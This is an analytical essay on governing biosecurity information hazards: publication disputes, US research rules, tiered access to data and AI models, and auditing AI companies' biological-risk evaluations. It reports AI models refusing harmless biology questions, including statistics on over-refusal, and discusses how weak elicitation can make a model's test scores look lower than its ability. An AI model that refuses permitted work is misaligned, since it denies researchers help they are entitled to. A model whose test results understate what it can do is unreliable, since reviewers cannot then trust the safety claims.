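All five papers, including both on H5N1, appeared in full. This doesn't mean that reviewers always give way, since these disputes are famous partly because somebody published. Three of the cases still resemble the unilateralist's curse, because one body with a good claim to judge said no and another said yes. The horsepox case comes closest, because authors can try one journal after another until one accepts. This doesn't prove that publishing was a mistake. There is no public evidence that an attacker has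 used any of the five papers, and experts still disagree about how much each helped defenders.

### Why journals are badly placed to decide

By the time an editor sees a paper, the experiment has succeeded and the authors may already have announced the result, as Fouchier did in Malta. An editor who refuses the paper can withhold some details, but not the fact that the work is possible. The refusal may also start a public dispute that draws attention to the result. Lewis and colleagues point out that such a dispute would reward people who want notoriety or citations, giving them a reason to produce more alarming work.

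Editors may also lack the knowledge to judge. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, told the National Academies that neither editors nor reviewers are properly trained to identify dual-use research of concern, and that it is unfair to expect journals to screen for it. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said that the journal had sought technical assessments of six papers in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of risk. That could mean that all six were safe, or that editors rarely feel able to refuse.

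After the H5N1 dispute, *Nature* adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. The reasons given by Philip Campbell, its editor at the time, were partly practical. Someone would have to hold the data and decide who could see it, and information shared with a whole university laboratory might not stay secret. A journal that accepts this reasoning can only publish everything or reject the paper. If it rejects the paper, the authors can submit it to another journal or post it on a preprint server, which makes papers public before peer review.

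The law can do little at this late stage. The Dutch government tried to use export controls on Fouchier's work, but lawyers who advised the National Academies explained that some American export controls exempt published research, so a scientist who is free to publish can end the restriction by publishing. They warned that stricter rules might encourage scientists to do this instead of asking the government for a security review.

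### Reviewing the work before it starts

A funder can ask for a safer design, or decline to fund the work, before the research produces any results. If it declines, few people hear of the idea. After the H5N1 dispute, the Department of Health and Human Services began requiring specialists from several fields to review certain bird flu proposals before it would fund them. Imperiale wanted funders to do this more generally, by identifying worrying projects at the outset and planning how to handle the results.

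Another opportunity to assess misuse risk is when scientists register a study, as James Smith and Jonas Sandbrink proposed in *Biosecurity in an age of open science* (2022). Scientists increasingly register studies before starting them, so that they can't later change the question to suit the data. The assessment would add little work for the invented team, since it has to specify its tasks and main outcome anyway. But a public entry describing which skills the team thinks an attacker needs could itself create an attention hazard, so the team might have to keep part of the entry private until a reviewer has approved it.

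An ethics application also comes early enough to change the design. A reviewer could ask the invented team to replace a revealing task with a less revealing one, or to keep group totals but destroy its notes on individual failures. After the trial, the reviewer can only argue about who sees those notes.

Early review relies on foresight, and a busy funding committee might not have predicted the mousepox result any better than the researchers did. A team therefore needs an agreed procedure for stopping and seeking another review when something unexpected happens. Early review also doesn't remove the unilateralist's curse if a team can choose among many reviewers. Unless funders follow common rules, a team that one funder turns away can apply to another, just as the horsepox team tried other journals.

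### American rules since May 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a disease-causing organism or toxin more harmful. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, ended its support for some foreign projects and suspended others, according to a notice summarised by the University of Maine. The Congressional Research Service reports that the order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research.

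The replacement took more than 14 months. The United States Government (2026) dated its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* 20 July and released it on 28 July. Earlier rules had covered a short list of organisms and types of experiment. The new policy bars federal agencies from funding research on any biological agent if the work could make the agent more dangerous in one of seven broad ways and could also seriously harm society. The biologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a longstanding critic of such work, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the ban covers experiments like those on H5N1.

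Most of the review now happens before funding. The lead scientist must state in writing whether a proposal meets or might meet the definition. If so, a committee of at least five specialists at the scientist's institution weighs the risks and benefits, and a single independent body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists said did not meet the definition. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours, a rule that would have suited the mousepox case. If the rules are violated, the institution can lose its funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. Journals are only advised to consider setting up stricter reviews.

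This puts the decision at a better stage, but it relies heavily on scientists to recognise the danger in their own work. Tim Stearns of Stanford told the National Academies in 2017 that few members of his well-regarded biology department knew much about dual-use policy, and that a scientist could become very senior without ever dealing with it. The new policy requires annual training, which may help.

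Critics also find the definition vague. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long favoured stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a co-author of the 2018 paper on information hazards, sees it as an attempt to discourage all research on infectious disease. According to the article, the 40 projects the government halted in 2025 remain paused, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This is some evidence that a broad definition covers work far from the worst case.

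Much depends on guidance from the funding agencies. One section of the policy gives them 120 days to issue it and another gives them 180, so the deadline is either 17 November 2026 or 16 January 2027. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period. The law firm Jones Day (2026) mentions no agency guidance in its 17 November newsletter entry on the policy. The 2025 suspensions stay in force until the guidance and the new review bodies exist.

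The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make a designed agent in a way that meets the definition. A group of officials will monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy gives this group no power to approve or stop a study, although Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes it as an oversight body.

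The policy's definition of serious harm to society says that such harm "could include an information hazard", but the definition matters only for research with a biological agent that could also have one of the seven outcomes. A trial showing which laboratory skills a chatbot can teach might create a considerable information hazard and still fall outside the policy, because nobody in the trial makes an organism more dangerous.

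### Who decides for studies of AI

Most decisions about testing AI models for biological risk fall to whoever runs the test. At an AI company, the staff usually choose the tests, interpret the results and decide what to publish. They know the model best, but their employer wants to release it. For example, OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the worst-case tests of gpt-oss, and the company then released the weights.

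Companies also bring in outside reviewers. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's trial, and METR examined OpenAI's method. SecureBio reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report and called this the first review of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. Outside reviewers can find mistakes that staff missed, but the company chooses them and controls what they see, and this work gives them no power to stop a release.

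Government institutes have less commercial interest in the answer and can consult intelligence agencies about real attackers. The UK AI Security Institute decides which of its own test results to publish. In the United States, companies consult federal officials about risks voluntarily, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The paper reports growing calls for the government to review new models as it does other sensitive technologies. Researchers cited in the paper warned that developers of specialised biological models often release them without even basic safety assessments.

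At a university, two boards would review the invented team's work, but neither is responsible for judging its main risk. The ethics board protects the volunteers. Under US regulations on research with human subjects, it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, which include misuse of the team's findings. The biosafety committee reviews laboratory hazards. In August, NIH (2026) proposed new rules for these committees, covering biomedical research "in laboratory settings" that involves known or potential biohazards. The rules would not cover a study done entirely on a computer, like the one by Zhang and colleagues.

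If the university receives federal money for life sciences, it would probably also have to check the team's laboratory trial against the new policy's definitions. The review would end there, because the trial makes nothing more dangerous. An independent researcher without federal funding who tests an open-weight model at home and posts the results online would not face even that check. Virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have proposed in *Nature* that dual-use policies should take account of AI, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

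Until somebody has a duty to review such studies, a team has to arrange its own review, as Hong and colleagues did with their board of specialists. The hypothetical team could appoint a similar board before recruiting volunteers, let it change the tasks as well as the paper, and agree in advance to accept a majority decision. The board should include somebody who doesn't work on AI evaluations and would be willing to say no. The weakness is that the team picks its own judges, and a less careful team can pick lenient ones or none.

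Developers could apply a common standard to many of these teams. A team that wants a commercial model with its biological safeguards switched off, as in the trial by Hong and colleagues, needs the developer's cooperation, and the developer could require an independent review first. Someone else would have to choose the reviewers, because otherwise the developer could use the requirement to block studies that might embarrass it. This doesn't work for open-weight models, because nobody has to ask permission to use them.

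## Sorting findings, data and tools by who may see them

Tiered access gives different audiences different amounts of detail and checks identities for the more sensitive parts. A review board can let everybody read the invented team's main result, send the task descriptions to specialists who have proved who they are, and give the notes on individual failures only to the developer. This is a practical middle course between publishing the whole report and publishing none of it, because material withheld from the public can still reach people who have a use for it. After the H5N1 dispute, *Nature* objected that somebody would have to hold the data and decide who could see it. Several groups have since tried to work out who that should be and what they should check.

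### Three tiers for reporting a test

The Frontier Model Forum drew up three reporting tiers for biological tests of AI, based on discussions with experts and its member companies. Testers share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so won't create an information hazard or an attention hazard.

| Tier | Who sees it | What normally belongs there | What may move, depending on the result |
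|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | The research question, the field of biology, an outline of the method, a description of the participants, results on public benchmarks, limitations | The names of the models, example tasks, the method of analysis, the main findings |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers | Detailed methods | The full threat model, detailed analysis of the results, an outline of how testers improved the model's performance |
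| Private | The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data, private test questions | Specific weaknesses in a model |

Details of a weakness can move to a wider tier once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Testers can tell a trusted network sooner that some model is exploitable, as long as they don't reveal which model or how. If a model crosses a danger threshold, they may publish little more than the overall level of risk. Some experts want greater openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A test that found no such ability reveals less hazardous information, and outsiders need the details to check the claim.

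The guidance is unclear about whether the invented team should name a model in which it finds a weakness. It advises naming a model that is already available to the public, even at some risk, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. But it also advises against publishing the name if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk. A team that finds such a weakness in a commercial model can't do both.

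The Forum gives both misuse and commercial confidentiality as reasons for keeping training data in the private tier, and its members are the companies whose models are being tested. A company could therefore withhold something embarrassing and let readers assume it was dangerous. Testers could make this harder by stating whether they withheld each item for safety or business reasons.

### The invented team's report, line by line

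The table sorts the team's report for two possible results, one in which the model made no measurable difference and one in which it got many beginners past a step that usually stops them. Where the Forum leaves the choice open, the table uses the more cautious option for the alarming result. "Private" means that only the developer and one government office may see the item.

| Line of the report | No measurable difference | Many beginners helped |
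|---|---|---|
| The question, and the random assignment to groups | Public | Public |
| The branch of biology | Public | Public, in broad terms |
| The number of volunteers and their training | Public | Public, in less detail |
| The name and version of the model | Public | Private until the developer has responded, then public |
| One example task | Public | Trusted networks |
| Overall success rates | Public, with margins of error | Public, as an overall level of risk |
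| Success rates for each step | Trusted networks, with a public summary | Private |
| The dangerous skill that each task represents | Trusted networks | Private |
| How the team got the best performance from the model | Public in outline, trusted networks in detail | Trusted networks in outline, private in detail |
| Any way past the model's safeguards | Private until fixed | Private until fixed |
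| Transcripts and notes on individual failures | Private | Private |
| The study's limits | Public, without naming the steps that the tasks left out | The same |

The team may not be able to put all of a study's findings in a single column. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the main result showed no significant benefit, but most of the smaller steps favoured the group with models. A trial like this could produce a reassuring main result and a worrying finding about one step, so the team should judge each finding by what it reveals, regardless of the main result.

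Moving items according to the result can also reveal the result. If the team would name the model after a null result but withhold the name after an alarming one, anyone who knows the policy can infer the result from the missing name. The team could avoid this by deciding before the trial to withhold the name for 90 days whatever the result, which would also give the developer time to respond. The same approach would work for the example task, but the delay would do more harm because readers need the task to judge a null result.

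### A journal accepts restricted data

In October 2025, Wittmann and co-authors published a paper in *Science* and put part of its evidence behind such a system. The paper showed that AI design software could help dangerous orders evade DNA manufacturers' screening, and that improved screening catches more of them.

In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes the project, which began in late 2023. The researchers worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. They delayed publication until the companies had widely adopted a fix, as researchers often do with software flaws. They then asked government agencies and other specialists what to publish, and received conflicting advice.

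The researchers gave the restricted data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Anyone who wants them must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS sorts the material into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software, so a scientist who needs only a summary doesn't have to receive the rest.

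Under the scheme, IBBIS can also release material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely. Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for managing an information hazard.

This answers much of *Nature*'s practical objection, since the journal doesn't have to hold the data or judge applicants. It also improves on the handling of the botulinum toxin, whose discoverer decided for himself who could have the bacteria. But the arrangement was expensive and suited an unusually favourable case, in which a few companies could install a fix before publication. Horvitz doesn't report how many people have applied, how many IBBIS refused, or how long they waited. His account shows that a leading journal will accept restricted evidence, but outsiders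 can't yet tell whether the restrictions work well. A scientist who finds a mistake in the restricted material might also be unable to explain it publicly because of the duty not to disclose.

### Restricting new data about pathogens

Some researchers want to apply tiers before anyone writes a paper or trains a model. In February 2026 a group including the lawyer Doni Bloomfield and the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu proposed in *Science* that governments restrict a narrow band of biological data. They are concerned mainly with specialised AI models that learn from genetic sequences and laboratory measurements instead of ordinary text. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), divides the data into five levels according to what a model could learn from them.

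| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access, whose activity the provider logs |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with an accredited identity |
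| 3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to people | Users with approval for a particular use |
| 4 | Changes that would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who have passed screening in advance |

At a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA, more than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls to prevent harmful uses of AI, but they did not endorse these five levels.

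For the two highest levels, Bloomfield and colleagues borrow a method that lets medical researchers study patients' records without taking copies. An approved scientist sends a program to a secure computer, the program analyses the data there, and a reviewer checks the results before releasing them. OpenSAFELY in England and a national collection of COVID-19 records in the United States already work this way. In the version for pathogens, the reviewer would look for dangerous biological information as well as private details, and scientists could not take away the weights of a model they had trained on the most hazardous data.

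Medical privacy rules also have problems that Bloomfield and colleagues want to avoid. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees of the agency's own staff decide who may see people's genetic data. The committees can take months, scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal to a neutral body. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write specific rules, so that scientists would not have to guess whether a vague definition applied. The rules would bind privately funded scientists too, but would cover only newly created data.

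The evidence for the levels is preliminary. Leaving out viral data weakens models on tasks involving viruses. But the highest levels assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict some of this from genetic sequences alone. If future models can do so reliably, restricting the measurements will achieve less. Public sequences collected before the rules took effect would also remain available for training.

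The band may be wider than it sounds. Level 1 could include genetic sequences from any virus that infects an animal or a plant, which would affect many people who study crop diseases or wildlife. Its controls are light compared with those at the top level, but registration and logging still add work, and somebody has to maintain the system.

A researcher at the University of Virginia raised a more serious worry in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The proposal would probably have put many of the studies that helped them in its upper levels. It allows exceptions during an outbreak, but an expert panel would have had to grant one in January, before anybody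 knew how large the outbreak would become. The researcher admires the proposal overall but asks for an exception that doesn't depend on slow deliberation. One possibility is to keep data from any new human outbreak open unless the board votes to restrict them. This would occasionally expose something hazardous, but delaying a vaccine by a few weeks could also lead to many deaths.

Another difficulty is that a secure computer powerful enough to train AI models is expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply, with users' fees to support it afterwards. That would help American laboratories more than those in poorer countries, which might face the same restrictions without the subsidy. Yet the scheme needs other countries to join, since data that one country restricts may be freely available in another.

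### Fewer refusals for vetted biologists

Developers of general-purpose language models can sort their users instead of their data. In *BioTIER*, the refusal test described earlier, Marshall and colleagues propose that models refuse a narrow set of catastrophic topics for nearly everyone, answer questions about dual-use research for verified scientists, and answer questions about harmless biology for anybody. Without the middle group, a developer has to give a virologist and an anonymous stranger the same answers.

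Refusing harmless questions along with dangerous ones hinders legitimate research. The model that refused the most dangerous prompts in *BioTIER*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most of the harmless questions it refused were about risky subjects, so a biologist working on something else would meet fewer refusals. Later measurements in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) show that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless prompts in October and about 57% in early November. A laboratory can't easily plan its work around a tool that changes this much within a month.

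Such refusals can fail to protect anyone, as a small comparison in bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) shows. A researcher asked several models a question about preparing patients' samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, and an expert colleague graded the best two open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. One question and one judge can't establish which models are best for biology, but the refusal kept nothing from a malicious user, who could have asked an open-weight model. It also gives honest scientists a reason to switch to models whose use nobody monitors.

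OpenAI accepts that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects while still blocking help with weapons. In April 2026, OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, to selected business customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research to improve human health and have strong security. OpenAI's *Request access* says that organisations the company can't admit now may be eligible later.

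OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the checks for access to its mainstream models. An applicant must have a verifiable identity and employer, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks the institution to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. The institution must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours. These conditions make the institution responsible for its members, which is sensible because it knows them better than OpenAI does.

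Anthropic is moving in the same direction. As of August 2026, its Claude Fable models were still blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, but Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. On a smaller scale, Anthropic may exempt projects funded by its rare-disease research grants if its biological filters block their work.

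Vetted access to tools can also favour defenders, as Lewis and colleagues recommended for information. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that organisations preparing for biological threats should have tools as powerful as the threats, and offers advanced models to selected developers and government partners. This benefits the public only if the recipients would otherwise have lacked such help and attackers can't get it elsewhere.

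### Why weights can't go back into a tier

All these programmes depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a report for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, Carter and Butchello (2026) use this fact to set different conditions for using a specialised biological model hosted by its developer and for downloading it. They sort models into four levels of risk. At the lowest, anyone may do either. At the second, anyone may use a hosted model, but only identifiable people with a legitimate affiliation may download it. At the highest, a hosted user needs a reason for access, and somebody downloading the model needs a specific project that requires it.

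The checks become stricter as the model's risk rises. An institutional email address may be enough for a low-risk model. For a riskier one, the developer might hold a video call, examine an identity document and look for publications. At the highest level, it would also check for evidence of the project, such as a grant, or contact a colleague who knows about the work. Carter and Butchello point out that hosting can widen access as well as control it, because scientists who lack powerful computers or programming skills can use a hosted model more easily than a downloaded one.

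Once a developer posts the weights publicly, it can't enforce any of these conditions, because it can't recall the copies. It can take down the download page or switch to a stricter licence, but neither stops someone who already has a copy and is willing to break the rules. A developer can therefore start with a hosted model and release the weights later, but can't do the reverse. Even if the developer withholds the weights, anyone with enough computing power can build an equivalent model if the code and training data are both public.

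Open models also limit what vetting a closed model's users can achieve. Marshall and colleagues found that the most permissive of their 52 models answered 379 of the 398 prompts that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users. Combining six models raised the total only to 388, so a malicious user would gain little from trying many. The test did not check whether the answers were correct, and a strong closed model might give much better ones. Vetting keeps only any such advantage from malicious users, and the advantage shrinks as open models improve.

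### How tiering fails

Tiered access can exclude legitimate researchers. Carter and Butchello report that the usual signs of legitimacy favour people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user of OpenAI's forum complained that ordinary academics in Brazil and elsewhere get blanket refusals while selected organisations get access. A single post can't show how common this is, but it is plausible given OpenAI's conditions, since a small laboratory may have no formal system for detecting misuse by its own staff.

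Excluding such people can also make everyone less safe, because outsiders may notice mistakes, as they did with the botulinum toxin. A programme can look for this exclusion by comparing approval rates and waiting times across countries and types of institution. It should also ask why some scientists never apply. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to use restricted terms or sequences on its AI platform, says that approval may take up to 30 days, which could lead a student to choose another project.

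Admitting people because of where they work causes the opposite error. The man the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax attacks would have passed almost any employment check, because he worked on anthrax vaccines at a US Army biodefence laboratory. Anthropic has also blocked users, including researchers, over possible work on biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. An employer can confirm someone's identity but may know little about why they want an answer. This error would show up as suspicious requests from approved accounts, so a programme has to keep monitoring people after it admits them. Carter and Butchello note that even a simple record of how many questions each user asks can reveal unusual behaviour.

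Stricter vetting stops more malicious applicants but also turns away more honest ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a programme and five are malicious (these numbers are invented). A check that rejects four of the five, along with 5% of the honest applicants, turns away about 500 honest people. A stricter check that rejects all five and 30% of the honest applicants turns away about 3,000. Stopping the fifth malicious applicant therefore denies access to about 2,500 more honest scientists. That might be worthwhile for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but hardly for one that answers undergraduate questions. Whether it is worthwhile also depends on what the rejected scientists would do next, since many could turn to an open-weight model.

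Leaks become more likely as more people get access. If each of 50 approved readers independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, deliberately or by accident, the chance of at least one leak is about 40%. Having fewer readers is safer, but it leaves fewer people to check the evidence or use it for defence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several ways to detect leaks of data, including access logs, alerts for unusual downloads, false records that no honest user should open, and hidden marks that identify the source of a copy. The marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and an attacker might plant one to incriminate somebody else. A reader could also remember the invented team's most sensitive finding and repeat it in a sentence. These methods would do little to detect that, so the team can limit the risk only by telling fewer people.

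Finally, restricted material may become easy to reproduce, as the botulinum toxin's sequence did once other scientists had the bacteria. The clearest sign is that an independent group publishes something equivalent, or that scientists find it quicker to recreate the material than to apply for it. By then the restriction may be delaying honest users more than attackers. However, beginners may still be unable to reproduce what experts can, so if the threat model concerns beginners, an expert's success is not enough reason to release the material.

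The invented team could test once a year whether its summary of the step that most often stops beginners is still worth keeping secret. It could ask a few vetted people with little laboratory training to identify that step and how to get past it, using current models and public papers. If they can do so easily, keeping the summary secret protects very little. The detailed notes may still deserve protection, because they record many different failures and what solved them. The test would also produce a new hazardous record, which the team would have to keep in the private tier or destroy.

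## Checking safety claims when the evidence is withheld

Tiered access lets a few approved people examine sensitive evidence, but everyone else has to judge a claim without it. A legislator may read that a new model gives beginners no meaningful help with biological weapons, but find that the company has withheld the test questions, the model's answers and the grading method. The company may have good reasons, but the legislator still has to decide how much of the claim to believe. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, calls the conflict between accountability and security a "transparency-security trade-off".

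### Why a company might shade its results

A company that wants to release a model benefits from finding it safe, and it can reach that finding without lying. It can test the model with the safeguards already on, make little effort to get the best performance out of it, or leave out the most worrying test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) note in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about Vioxx for five years. These cases show what commercial pressure can do, but they aren't evidence that AI companies have done the same. The AI examples are milder and concern general ability. Some companies have tried several versions of a model to raise their score on a particular benchmark, or compared their own model with rivals' outdated scores.

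A company can also benefit from exaggerating the danger. A model dangerous enough to worry governments sounds powerful to investors, and public alarm may help the company obtain rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow or that restrict open-weight models. The same company can have both incentives, and might describe AI in general as very dangerous but its latest product as safe enough to sell. But a motive doesn't show that a claim is false, and outsiders can rarely establish a company's motives. It is more useful to ask what the company would have published if the result had gone the other way.

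Secrecy about hazards makes either kind of distortion easier, because readers can't tell whether a company withheld a test because it was hazardous or because it was badly designed. Most of the facts that would expose a bad test are harmless. Knowing that a test had only 12 questions, or that the testers never tried internet search, doesn't help anyone make a weapon.

### Testimony from an unpublished study

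In July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that models could already supply some hard-to-find steps towards a biological weapon. He also warned of a substantial risk that they would be able to supply all the missing steps within two or three years. Both claims relied on Anthropic's unpublished work with biosecurity experts.

The public still can't check his claims about the 2023 models. The weak results of the early controlled studies don't refute those claims, because a model might occasionally supply an obscure step without improving most people's plans.

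His forecast is easier to assess. In mid-2025, at the near end of his range, models helped novices considerably with written problems, but Hong and colleagues found no significant overall benefit in the laboratory. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. By September 2026, just past the far end of the range, Anthropic would no longer give that assurance about its current models. The public evidence therefore doesn't show that models could supply every missing step within the period Amodei forecast, though a warning about a risk isn't wrong merely because the worst outcome didn't happen by then.

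Amodei could have made his claim much easier to judge without revealing any of the missing steps. He could have published how many questions the experts asked, how often the model answered correctly, and the comparison with internet search that 1a3orn wanted.

### A standard for describing secret tests

STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues, specifies what companies should disclose about such tests in model reports, the documents they publish with a new model and often call system cards. It has 28 criteria, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society commented on drafts. The standard applies to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, with only preliminary guidance for trials with volunteers.

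| Part of the standard | What the report should state | Problem this could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The attacker, the route to harm, the ability tested, and the scores that would show it is present or absent | The test measures the wrong ability |
| Content and marking | The number and type of questions, a sample question, who wrote the answers, and how far markers agreed | The test is small, easy or unreliable |
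| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, and how testers tried to get its best performance | The model scored badly because nobody tried hard |
| Performance | Typical scores, margins of error, the number of runs, and results under other conditions | The company reported a lucky run |
| Baseline | How people scored, who they were and how their test differed, or why there is no human comparison | Readers can't tell whether a score is high or low |
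| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, the time allowed for review, and notable disagreements | The company would have reached the same conclusion whatever the result |

Elicitation matters because a model's score depends on the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and the number of attempts it gets. Meta, for example, found that its biological test results varied with the instructions and with how testers connected the tools. If a company reports a low score without describing its elicitation methods, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the testers failed to draw it out.

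STREAM's worked examples show how much a company can explain about a test without revealing its questions. In one, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory problem-solving. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% probably lacks expert ability, but a higher score is only slight evidence of that ability. The company should also report whether it chose the 60% threshold before or after it saw the model's score.

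If a sample question is hazardous, the company can black out the pathogen and the crucial steps but leave enough to show how difficult the task is. It can withhold other sensitive details from the public without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. With this arrangement, called attestation, readers don't have to trust the company alone, but they do have to trust the independent body. They also need to know what it checked, because a statement that the company shared its full method is much weaker than a statement that the method was sound.

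The standard assesses only how well a company describes its tests, so a company could meet every criterion by giving an honest and complete account of a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Some of them work at METR and SecureBio, which assess AI models, so they know the subject well but also stand to benefit from demand for outside review.

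### Three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, used it to compare OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers these three reports because they were among the most detailed available.

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully, and for eight, at least one met it fully. No single report came close to matching these combined results. For any one test, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria even partly, and Google DeepMind's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's report met 11 of 20 for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Each company could have improved its report considerably by including the kinds of information another had already published.

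Because of the omissions, a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed an improvement from o1 to o3. OpenAI had used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which a model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. On the harder version that SecureBio recommends, in which a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. SecureBio published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI had not ignored it.

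Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder version of that test. Even so, legislators can learn more from a comparison with experts than from one with earlier models.

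Anthropic described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons in such general terms that readers couldn't tell whether it required planning or only recalling facts. None of the three companies published a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific evidence that would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out some of this to avoid helping attackers or competitors. That is plausible for elicitation methods, which can overlap with methods for bypassing a model's safeguards, but much less plausible for the evidence that would have changed a conclusion.

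The comparison is limited because three people applied their own standard to three reports written before it existed. They couldn't test whether companies would follow it, but they did invite each company to dispute its marks. Nobody appears to have published a later comparison using STREAM, although Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

Comparing published reports also can't reveal tests that a company ran but never mentioned. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later proposal for reporting, proposes that companies state how they handle unreported tests, which earlier versions of a model they tested, and who received the results at each stage. It also suggests cryptographic hashes for plans that must stay private. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The hypothetical team could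 publish the hash of its tasks and success threshold before its trial, and a reviewer could later confirm that the team hadn't altered either. The hash would not show whether the tasks were good, and a team could still register several plans and mention only one.

### Why claims of inability need more openness

A company that claims its model can't help an attacker should usually publish more about its tests than a company that reports a danger. Suppose that 20 of 100 models are dangerous and that no test flags a safe one. A careful test that detects 18 of the dangerous models clears 82 models, of which two (about 2%) are dangerous. A careless test that detects only six clears 94, of which 14 (about 15%) are dangerous. Every model that either test flags is dangerous, so readers need to know how good the test was mainly when it finds nothing.

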